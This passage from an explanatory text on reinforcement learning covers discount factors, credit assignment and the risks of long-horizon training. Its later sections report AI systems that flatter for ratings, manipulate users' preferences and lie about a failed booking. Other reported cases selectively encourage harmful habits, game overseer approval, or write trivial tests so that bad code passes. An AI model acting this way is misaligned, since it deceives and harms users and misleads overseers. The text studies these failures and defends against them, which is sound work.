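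A designer therefore needs two values of γ, one for judging policies and one for training them. The judging γ should come from the target, and the training γ can be whatever value produces the policy that scores best under the judging γ.

### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that the best training γ can be much lower than the judging γ. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. For each problem they collected small datasets, each containing between 5 and 50 ten-step runs of random actions. From each dataset they built a model of the problem, found the best policy in that model for various values of γ, and scored each policy in the true problem at γ = 0.99.

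Planning with the true discount factor of γ = 0.99 was usually a mistake. The best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data.

The explanation is overfitting, in which a method mistakes chance patterns in its data for real ones. When γ = 0 and the rewards are known, the only candidate for best policy is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the model predicts about the future. As γ rises, more policies become candidates. In problems of this size, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best under some model once γ is high enough. The planner picks the candidate that scores highest in its model, and with many candidates and little data, that policy may score highest only by chance.

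Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much a policy can lose:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n]

Here γₑ is the judging discount factor, γ is the planning discount factor and R is the largest possible reward. S, A and P are the numbers of states, actions and candidate policies, and n is the number of times each action appears in the data for each state. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from planning less far ahead, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second term is the loss from errors in the model, which grows quickly with γ and shrinks as n grows. An intermediate value of γ usually gives the lowest limit.

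This result is easy to overextend. In the random problems, each action leads to one of five states by chance, so its effects probably fade within a few steps and a short horizon misses little. But a tutor planning at γ = 0.7 would never teach a lesson whose benefit comes a year later, however good its model. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, show that when the model is accurate, the loss from a short horizon depends on the structure of the rewards and the transitions between states.

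In practice, the training γ is best chosen by testing. Jiang and colleagues split their data, planned on one part with each candidate γ, and scored the resulting policies with γ = 0.99 in a model built from the other part. This came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. They warn that a shortsighted policy can look too good when the part used for scoring is small. *POMRL* (2022) extends the idea to learners that face a series of related tasks, where the best horizon lengthens as the learner gains knowledge.

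### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

A designer can avoid choosing γ by maximising the average reward per step over an unlimited future. But this average ignores anything earned in a finite time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A tutor who earns 20 points per session from the start has the same average as one who makes the student miserable for 1,000 sessions and then earns 20 points per session. The criterion also fails for anything that ends, such as a human life. Dewanto and Gallagher note that if a task stops and earns nothing afterwards, every policy has a long-run average of zero.

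Blackwell optimality is a stricter criterion, which requires a policy to be best for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy also has the highest possible average reward, but the criterion counts the early sessions too, so it rules out the 1,000 miserable ones. In the tutor example with no last session, always teaching is best for every γ above 0.75, so it is Blackwell-optimal.

Blackwell proved that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite, but the threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves the known bounds on this threshold and cites examples in which the horizon needed grows roughly as 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is on the order of a million steps.

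A more basic objection for human welfare is that a Blackwell-optimal policy accepts any finite loss in return for a permanent gain, however small. It would give up 1,000 points today for an extra 0.01 points every day forever, but over 80 years the person would get back only about 290 points. A designer who knows roughly how long the benefits can last should use that period as the horizon.

The criterion suits problems in which one aim should take strict priority over another. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to language models that reason before answering, to train them to give the shortest responses among those with the highest success rate. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and can be right 80% of the time after 100 steps or 90% of the time after 500. At γ = 0.999, the short response scores 0.72 and the long one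 0.55, so training would favor the less accurate response. At γ = 0.9999, the scores are 0.79 and 0.86, so it would favor the more accurate one.

### Discounting that makes a learner abandon its plan

The weights don't have to shrink by the same factor at each step. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1+kt), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a learner prefers $1 now to $1.10 one step later, but it prefers $1.10 after 366 steps to $1 after 365. Once the 365 steps have passed, it prefers the $1. Present bias causes this kind of reversal in people.

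The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on the delay, a constant γ is the only form of discounting that avoids such reversals. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an extreme example. A learner always counts the next two steps in full and ignores everything later. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now or wait one step for 2/3. It waits, but then it can get 3/4 by waiting again, and so on. It always plans to collect at the next step and never does, so it earns nothing.

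A fixed end date avoids this problem because the learner uses the same end date in every calculation. The ten-session tutor worked this way. If it had always looked ten sessions ahead, it would have kept teaching to the end of the course, counting benefits from sessions that would never take place, and scored 95 instead of 101.

A designer who wants hyperbolic discounting can make the policy depend on how much time has passed, so that the learner still follows the plan that was best at the start. Moghimi and colleagues found that such policies learned faster and earned more reward than ones that ignored the time. But this approach prioritizes the initial preferences over all later ones, and the designer has to defend that choice.

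### Serving people with different discount rates

A group whose members discount at different constant rates does not discount at a constant rate as a whole. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a cost of $1 million each that year and then earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted value of each plan in millions of dollars.

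| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to expand immediately and Bob never wants to, but the highest total comes from waiting two years. An agent carrying out this plan must keep track of how many years have passed. If it recalculates from scratch after two years, it faces the same table and waits again, so the hotel never expands.

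*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proved that the difficulty is general. No reward that ignores history can combine the preferences of people with different discount factors if the combined preferences must be rational, must still favor the original plan as time passes, and must treat two options as equal whenever everyone involved does. The solution is to multiply each person's weight by that person's own discount factor after every step. Bob's weight then shrinks faster than Alice's, and after two years the agent expands the hotel as planned.

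Under this rule the most patient person eventually decides everything, as Bahmani and colleagues also found. That seems unfair to Bob, who will be just as impatient in ten years. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade, so that people's current preferences regain some influence.

The problem disappears if everyone has the same discount factor. Imposing a shared factor is easier to justify for a system that aims at lifetime welfare than for one that carries out people's wishes.

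### Choosing a horizon and testing it

1. Measure how long the benefits take. In past experiments, follow the difference between the treated group and the comparison group until it stops growing. Suppose a lesson's benefit takes 200 days to appear.
2. Set the judging γ so that a benefit at that delay keeps most of its weight. An effective horizon equal to the delay is too short, because it leaves only about 37%. A horizon ten times as long leaves about 90%, which here means 2,000 days, or γ = 0.9995 per day. If the task has a known end, γ = 1 with a fixed end date is simpler.
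3. Check whether the algorithm can learn with that γ. If it can't, use longer steps, such as weeks instead of days, or a surrogate that arrives sooner.
4. Train policies at several horizons, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, with several runs of each. Equal jumps in γ would miss most of the interesting range, since the horizon grows tenfold between 0.99 and 0.999.
5. Score all the policies with the judging γ, over a period long enough for the benefits to appear. Scoring each policy with its own training γ would be meaningless, because 1 point a step is worth 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

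If the same policy performs best across a wide range of horizons, the exact setting matters little. If the best policy changes near the chosen horizon, the designer needs a better estimate of the delay and size of the benefit before relying on either policy. A score that falls as the training horizon grows suggests noisy learning or too little data, and repeating the test with more data can confirm this. A score that keeps rising is encouraging only if a separate measurement of the benefit also rises.

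## Assigning credit when the reward arrives late

A learner with a long horizon and a complete record of the late benefit can still fail, because it also has to work out which of its actions caused that benefit. If a tutor gives a hundred replies before a student does well in a test, perhaps three of them made the difference. Other events before the test also affected the score, and their effects are noise to the learner.

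### How much data a late effect takes

Suppose an action adds 1 point to a total over 100 steps, and chance adds independent noise with a variance of 1 at each step. The total then has a variance of 100. To compare this action with an alternative, the learner tries each of them n times. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / effect² ≈ 15.7 × variance / effect²

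This comes to about 1,570 episodes per option. If the same effect appeared immediately, with only one step's noise, about 16 would be enough. For a tutor, an episode might be a whole course with one student, so settling this choice would take more than 3,000 students. An effect half as large would take four times as many.

After only 50 episodes per option, the learner would almost never mistake the direction of the immediate effect, but it would get the direction of the late effect wrong 31% of the time.

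When a reward arrives late, designers usually try to make learning steadier by lowering the discount factor, cutting episodes short or adding a signal that arrives sooner. Each of these changes can give the immediate reward more influence over the policy. Anderson and colleagues describe the result as training that gravitates towards whatever signal is dense and available. This can happen even when the late reward is in the data.

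### Three ways to learn from the same chain

In a simple example, each student goes through three states (a lesson, practice and revision) and then takes a test. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, with no discount. The learning algorithm keeps an estimate V of the chance of passing from each state. All three estimates start at 0.5, and the first student passes.

The simplest method, called Monte Carlo, waits for the full return G and moves every estimate part of the way towards it:

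V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

Here α is the step size. With α = 0.5, all three estimates rise to 0.75.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves each estimate towards the one that follows it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward on the way to the next state s′. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a driver who expected to be home in 30 minutes and is stuck in a traffic jam. After 25 minutes the driver expects the trip to take 50, and can correct the first estimate without waiting to get home. On the student's chain, though, the lesson and the practice both led to states that still had an estimate of 0.5, so only the revision estimate changes.

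Eligibility traces are a compromise in which each state keeps a trace that rises by 1 when the student visits it and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every later step. When a prediction is wrong, the learner corrects the prediction for every state in proportion to its trace. With λ = 0.5, the traces at the end of the chain are 1 for revision, 0.5 for practice and 0.25 for the lesson.

| Estimate after one student passes | Lesson | Practice | Revision |
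|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TD learning (λ = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Traces with λ = 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

If the next two students also pass, plain TD learning leaves the lesson's estimate at 0.5 after the first student and raises it only to 0.5625 after the second. In a chain of 20 states, the first change to the starting state's estimate would be about half a millionth.

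This student may have passed by luck, so TD learning may not be the worst of the three, even though it looks that way here. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) describes a player who reaches an unfamiliar position in a board game, moves from there to a position known to lose 90% of the time, and then happens to win. TD learning rates the unfamiliar position as bad because it led to one that usually loses, and this is probably right. Learning from the full return would rate it as a winning position because of this one game.

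How much this saves depends on whether different actions lead to the same later states. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) uses the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 10% click through to the checkout, and 5% of those buy something. Counting sales directly gives about five per version, with a typical chance error of 45%. TD learning multiplies each version's click rate by the rate of buying at the checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions. The error falls to about 10%, and part of that is the same for every version, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

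In a simulated chain of 120 steps, Cheikhi and Russo found that TD learning cut the squared error in a state's value to about a fifth. For the difference in value between two states, which a learner needs in order to choose, the error was up to 100 times smaller. This error also stopped growing with the length of the chain, because everything after the point where two paths meet cancels out.

However, TD learning can introduce bias. Suppose one version of the page uses a misleading promise to bring 20% of visitors to the checkout, but only 1% of them buy. Its true sales rate is 0.2%, the lowest of any version, but TD learning estimates it at about 1% and ranks it first. The method treats reaching the checkout as a surrogate for buying, and Prentice's criterion fails here because the chance that a visitor at the checkout buys depends on which version they saw. Adding more history to the state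 removes this bias, but Cheikhi and Russo warn that if the state is too detailed, visitors' paths never share a state and TD learning loses its advantage.

Sutton tested values of λ on a random walk through a row of states, with ten walks in each training set. Waiting for the full return (λ = 1) gave the worst estimates. The best value was 0 when the learner could go over the same walks repeatedly, and near 0.3 when it saw them only once. These values are specific to that small problem, so a designer has to find the best λ for a new task by testing.

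Traces also assign credit only by how recent a state or action is. At λ = 0.9 and γ = 1, an action 100 steps before the reward has a trace of about 0.00003. A pleasantry in the last session would get far more direct credit for a test result than the explanation in the first session that made the result possible.

### Paying the reward when its cause occurs

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proved that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay. They proposed removing the delay by giving the reward earlier. They train a neural network with memory on finished episodes to predict the final return at every step. Each step then receives the change in that prediction as its reward.

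Suppose the network predicts a test score of 50 at the start of a course. The prediction rises to 65 after the tutor teaches a difficult idea, stays there for two routine sessions, and drops to 60 after the student misses a session. The student scores 62. The redistributed rewards are the starting 50, then +15, 0, 0 and −5, and a final correction of +2 for the network's error. They add up to 62, the same as the original reward. Because every episode keeps its total, the best policy stays the best, as with the potential-based shaping rewards described earlier.

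This guarantee holds even if the network is wrong, but only for a learner that adds up all the rewards. For example, praise might make students ask more questions without improving their scores. If the network predicts higher scores for students who ask questions, it will reward the tutor for praise right away and subtract that reward at the end of the course. A learner that treats the first reward as the whole effect will praise too much. The method is fast largely because it treats early rewards this way, which is exact only when the predictions are perfect.

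In artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned much faster than the older methods, and its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay. Its gains were more modest on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than a standard algorithm on 32 and finished with a higher score on 29. The clearest gains came in four games that the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where the program releases the ball long before it learns how many pins it hit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the network takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

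Later researchers looked for simpler ways to divide up a return, and *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several. One fits a reward to every step so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. Another spreads the return evenly over all the steps, and steps that occur mostly in high-return episodes still receive more reward on average. A third fits the return using a random sample of the steps, which takes less computation but is somewhat less accurate.

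### What the outcome reveals about the action

Another approach starts from the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) compares the probability π that the policy takes an action in a given state with the probability h that it took that action there, given what happened later. The ratio h/π measures how relevant the action was to the outcome.

Suppose a tutor teaches half the time in some state, and half of all students later pass. Among those who pass, 80% had been taught. The ratio for teaching is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and for telling it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If passing is worth 1 point and there are no other rewards, an action's advantage over the tutor's usual mixture is

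(h/π − 1) × chance of passing

which gives +0.3 for teaching and −0.3 for telling. Suppose the tutor also tells a joke in half the sessions, and half the students who pass had heard one. The ratio for the joke is 1, so it gets no credit, however close to the test it came. Each result also provides information about both actions, including the one the tutor didn't take.

The researchers tested the idea on small problems built to defeat older methods. In one, the first choice determined whether the last reward was +1 or −1, and all the states in between looked identical to the learner. A method that relied on estimates for those states failed to learn. A method that waited for the full return did learn, but it did worse as the researchers added noise along the way. The hindsight method that used the final state was the most robust. A hindsight method that used the total return instead did no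 better than the one that waited for the full return, because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise.

These were toy problems, and it was still unclear whether a learner could estimate h in a larger one. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied how to do this from limited data, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) tried to make the ratio more stable. The ratio can be unstable because the learner divides by π. If the policy takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.02 in h changes the ratio by 2.

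The idea reached language models in 2026, when *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* applied it to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Its method needs an extra pass through the model to estimate h, which made it the slowest of the methods that *GraphHCA* (2026) compared, at about 10 seconds. *GraphHCA* avoids this pass by estimating only one number per state, the chance of success. For a task that ends in success or failure, the ratio equals that chance after the action divided by the chance before it. For example, an action that raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5.

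### One reward for a long task

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. A common starting point is GRPO, a method in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's credit is its score minus the average score. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so every token (a word or part of a word) in a successful attempt gets +0.75 and every token in a failed one gets −0.25.

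This works reasonably well for a mathematics problem answered in a single turn, but agents often take between 10 and more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes a fatal mistake in the third turn, GRPO penalises the dozens of sensible actions that follow as heavily as the mistake. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one, which matches the ratio of 1,570 to 16 episodes. Some agents trained this way develop repetitive behaviour.

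More informative outcomes help to some extent. *T1* (2026) trains an agent to work on the command line, where one batch of attempts takes hundreds of hours of machine time and a pass-or-fail result provides one bit per attempt. The researchers instead score each attempt by how many of the task's automatic checks it passes, and a learned value function spreads this score over the steps. The agent solved 27.9% of a set of especially long tasks, about the same as Gemini-3.1-Pro. That figure reflects the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the scoring contributed.

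Many designers score each step with a process reward model. Zhang regards these models as a form of credit assignment. One way to train them is to restart the language model many times from the end of a step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If it succeeds 80% of the time from the end of one step but only 30% of the time from the end of the next, the second step was probably a mistake.

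Step scores can also lead to reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model may learn to write steps that look plausible while its answers become less reliable. PURE, a method Zhang describes, reduces one version of this problem by valuing a solution by its lowest-scoring remaining step. If scores are added, a solution with steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 totals 2.8 and ranks above one with three sound steps scored 0.7 each, which totals 2.1. If the minimum is used instead, the second solution ranks higher, with 0.7 against 0.1.

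The evidence on whether step rewards help is mixed. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the average step score to the final outcome and reports that this helps on long tasks. *RLVP* (2026) concludes that most learned step rewards are fragile once a model optimises them, and cites work in which simple per-turn rewards worsened performance.

The learner can also vary how finely it assigns credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes coarse credit for the whole attempt with noisier credit for each step. The mix depends on how unlikely the model's response was by its own probabilities. On simulated household tasks and online shopping, this approach had the highest average success rates of the methods compared. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another survey, lists a project that revives a selective form of Sutton's eligibility traces.

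### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Tasks for agents usually have a clear end. When a person is working something out with a chatbot, what matters is often how a reply changes the rest of the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate this directly:

1. The chatbot writes a candidate reply.
2. A second language model plays the user, with a goal that the chatbot can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns.
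3. The program scores the whole conversation for success at the task and for how engaging it was, and subtracts a penalty for length.
4. The reply's reward is the average score over several such continuations.

In symbols, the reward for reply m after history h is

MR(m) = E[R*(h, m, future turns)]

where R* is the score of the whole conversation and E is the average over possible futures. This is a Monte Carlo estimate that starts from the reply itself, so noise from earlier in the conversation affects every candidate equally.

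One of their examples resembles the tutor's choice. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, without saying how to treat punctuation or common words. One reply guesses and provides the code, while the other asks. A model that scored immediate helpfulness rated the guess higher. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the guess was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers simulated two or three further turns, the question scored far higher. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and the computation required.

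The researchers trained a small model on three kinds of task and compared it with the original model, and with the original model instructed to ask questions.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
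| Document editing: engagement, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain in task performance of 18.5% relative to the better of the two comparisons. The absolute gains are between about 2 and 4 points. Engagement improved much more, but a language model judged it, and a similar judgement was part of the training reward.

The test with people is therefore more persuasive. The researchers asked 201 people to write a document over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. People were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model, and they finished 10.4% sooner. Ratings of the original fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. People took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, and one user complained that it kept asking the same things.

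CollabLLM also asks for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90% for the original model. It did ask for clarification in more of the ambiguous cases, 53% compared with 16%.

The method extends the reward beyond a single reply to the next few turns, and the participants judged their documents the same day. The method can't give credit for anything the simulated user doesn't show, such as whether the person writes better next year.

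### Recognising a credit failure

The typical sign of a credit failure is that the logged rewards rank teaching above telling over the whole period, the discount factor is high enough to count the difference, and the trained tutor still tells. Three changes can help to confirm it, because none of them alters what the learner should ultimately do:

- Collect more data. Four times as many episodes halve the chance error. If the tutor starts to teach, noise was hiding the effect.
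- Pay the late reward sooner. In a simulation, the designer knows which action caused the benefit and can reward it immediately. If the learner then succeeds, the delay was the obstacle.
- Add step rewards that cancel over the episode. These leave the best policy unchanged, so if the trained policy improves, the learner hadn't found the best one before.

Step rewards that don't cancel can change the policy by changing the goal, which makes their effects harder to interpret. The designer should compare all versions on the original late reward and keep everything else the same. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) is a good example. It compares trip-planning agents trained with identical data, starting models and settings, but with rewards that ranged from frequent to a single one for success.

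If none of these changes helps, the tutor may rarely have tried teaching, and no method can learn much about an action that is missing from the data. Counting how often each action occurs is worth doing before buying a larger computer.

The data may also be insufficient to assign credit. Zhang proves that a text record can leave open even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a human tutor teaches students who look rested and gives the answer to those who look tired. Tiredness isn't recorded in the log, and everyone passes. If the rested students would have failed without the teaching and the tired ones would have passed either way, teaching helps. If the rested students would have passed anyway and teaching would have made the tired ones fail, it harms. The log is the same in both cases, so adding more students to it wouldn't show which is true.

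A designer can return a program to a saved state and try both actions, but can't do this with a student. The designer therefore has to choose at random between telling and teaching for some students, then wait for their results.

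## Deciding how far ahead the learner may optimise

Better credit assignment helps a tutor find whatever raises its later rewards, including ways to raise its ratings without helping the student. With honest ratings, looking further ahead raised the tutor's total from 80 to 101, but looking further ahead lowers it once the tutor can also flatter.

### A tutor who can flatter

Suppose a flattering session is rated 7 and adds 2 points to every later rating, because a student who feels admired rates more leniently. The session's true benefit is only 4, and it does the student no lasting good. Telling is still rated 8. Teaching is still rated 5 and adds 1 point to both the rating and the benefit of every later session.

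A one-step learner compares only the immediate rewards of 8, 7 and 5, so it tells every time, because telling earns the 8. For a learner that counts all ten sessions, flattering in session t loses 1 point compared with telling but gains 2 points in each of the 10 − t sessions that remain, so it gains more than it loses in every session except the last.

| Plan | Total ratings | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
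| Always tell | 80 | 80 |
| Flatter nine times, then tell | 161 | 44 |
| Teach six times, then tell | 101 | 101 |

The farsighted tutor gets twice the ratings of the shortsighted one and does about half as much good. No horizon in between solves the problem, because flattery always earns higher total ratings than teaching. Flattery earns more than telling once the tutor counts one session beyond the current one, while teaching earns more than telling only if the tutor counts more than three. If the course has no last session, the tutor tells when γ is below 1/3 and flatters when γ is above it. A designer who set γ above 0.75 to make the tutor teach would get flattery instead.

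Letting the learner plan further ahead therefore helps only if the designer can trust the signal. Otherwise, the designer can try to keep the learner shortsighted, but this is harder than it seems.

### Shortsighted learners that invested in the future anyway

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. A myopic learner should have no incentive to change them, because doing so raises the score only later. The researchers tested whether learners set to γ = 0 behave this way.

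In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so a learner that considers only its immediate reward should always defect, and a standard algorithm did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Those that happened to cooperate scored higher when the learners were compared, so they were copied more often.

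A company can build the same outer loop without noticing. Suppose it trains several tutors on immediate ratings and keeps the one with the highest total rating at the end of the course. A version that flatters more will tend to win. After a few rounds, the company has a flattering tutor, even though it never trained any version to raise later ratings.

Q-learning, another common algorithm, failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time at γ = 0. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate in rounds when its previous cooperation was being rewarded, and it attributed the gain to its current action.

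Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next learner. For tutors, this would mean giving the student a new tutor every session, which removes the incentive to teach along with the incentive to flatter. Rotation mostly worked in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw drifted away. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

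The researchers built those reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly real readers respond. It does show that a system can acquire foresight in ways other than through its discount factor. A designer who wants a myopic learner also has to check how the company chooses between versions.

### When the person's preferences can change

The flattered student becomes more lenient but presumably still wants to learn. A system can also change what people want. In the model of Bob and the conspiracy theories, converting Bob yielded more reward at any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a person who can switch from one set of preferences to another but can't switch back. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the change than without it, every optimal policy brings about the change once the horizon is long enough.

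The advantage can be tiny. Suppose that changing someone's tastes loses 50 points of reward in total and afterwards gains 0.1 points a day. A system with a one-year horizon leaves the person's tastes alone, but one with a two-year horizon changes them, because the gains exceed the loss after 500 days.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count. Scoring each moment by what Bob wants at that moment rewards the learner for converting him. Scoring every moment by what he wants at the end is worse, because the converted Bob's preferences then set the whole score, and even a learner with a one-step horizon gains by converting him. Using his original preferences protects Bob, but a therapy chatbot that always serves the wishes a client arrived with may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise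 have come to question.

The strictest rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. In some of the examples, including Bob's, the only acceptable policy is then to do nothing. The researchers conclude that each of the eight rules either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

Tutors are supposed to change students, so they can't avoid the issue by leaving students as they are. Someone has to decide which changes count as learning, because choosing a horizon doesn't determine that.

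### Training on feedback from users

By 2024 companies were interested in training chatbots directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and researchers could study the incentive in language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of travelling.

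In another task, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue, and some gave good ratings only when the chatbot encouraged it. When these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their personality and encouraged the habit, but gave everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training, and an average over all users would also have hidden the problem.

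The obvious safeguards did not work well. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

These results are limited evidence about the effect of longer horizons. Harm appeared in conversations of only one or two steps. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. That is plausible given the theory, but their experiments don't test it. The simulated users were also probably easier to exploit than most people are.

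Developers of commercial chatbots have since run into milder versions of the problem. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-ups were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The developers still use the signal, but only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This reduces optimisation for a weak signal, but the ranking still favours replies that people like at the time.

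### One-step training with a forecast

If a long horizon rewards flattery and a short one never rewards teaching, a designer can try to get the foresight from somewhere other than the learner's own later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues do this with MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each state s, the learner picks the action a with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

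Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. The learner does not add any reward or approval from later steps.

Suppose an experienced teacher oversees the tutor. The teacher correctly expects teaching in session t to bring 10 − t points of later benefit and sees no later use in flattery. The three actions then score as follows, leaving out whatever earlier sessions have added to all three:

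- telling: 8
- teaching: 5 + (10 − t) = 15 − t
- flattering: 7

The scores for telling and teaching match the shaped rewards worked out earlier, so the tutor again teaches six times and then tells, for a benefit of 101. The forecast doesn't have to be perfect, because the tutor would never flatter unless the teacher believed that flattery adds more than a third of a point to every later session.

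The approval is a kind of shaping reward, but it works here only because the learner is myopic. If a tutor with the same approval counted all ten sessions, it would again include later ratings in its total. Teaching in session t would be worth 25 − 2t and flattering 27 − 2t, so the tutor would still flatter nine times. Rewarding good steps is therefore not enough when the learner also gains from how its steps affect later rewards.

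Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem about control incentives. Roughly, a learner has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and that thing affects its training reward. An ordinary learner has this incentive over every later state and reward, whereas a MONA learner has it only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, so it gains nothing by making a student more lenient next week.

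The overseer's approval is still on that list, so the learner can gain by making an action look more useful than it is. The theorem also concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A myopic learner can take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happens to score well, and a model may have bad habits from earlier training.

Two further results show that one-step training need not produce shortsighted behaviour. If the approval equals the return an expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as a perfect imitation of the expert. If it equals the highest return available, MONA finds the best policy as judged by the measured reward. An overseer who relied on a perfect forecast of the tutor's later ratings would approve flattery, so the overseer has to forecast the benefit to the student instead.

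### Writing tests and pushing boxes

In the programming experiment described at the start, ordinary training produced easy tests and bad code, while one-step training with the same rewards did better. After about 500 training steps, the difference was clear on a problem that asked for a program to sort a list. The ordinary learner wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA learner wrote one that sorted the list.

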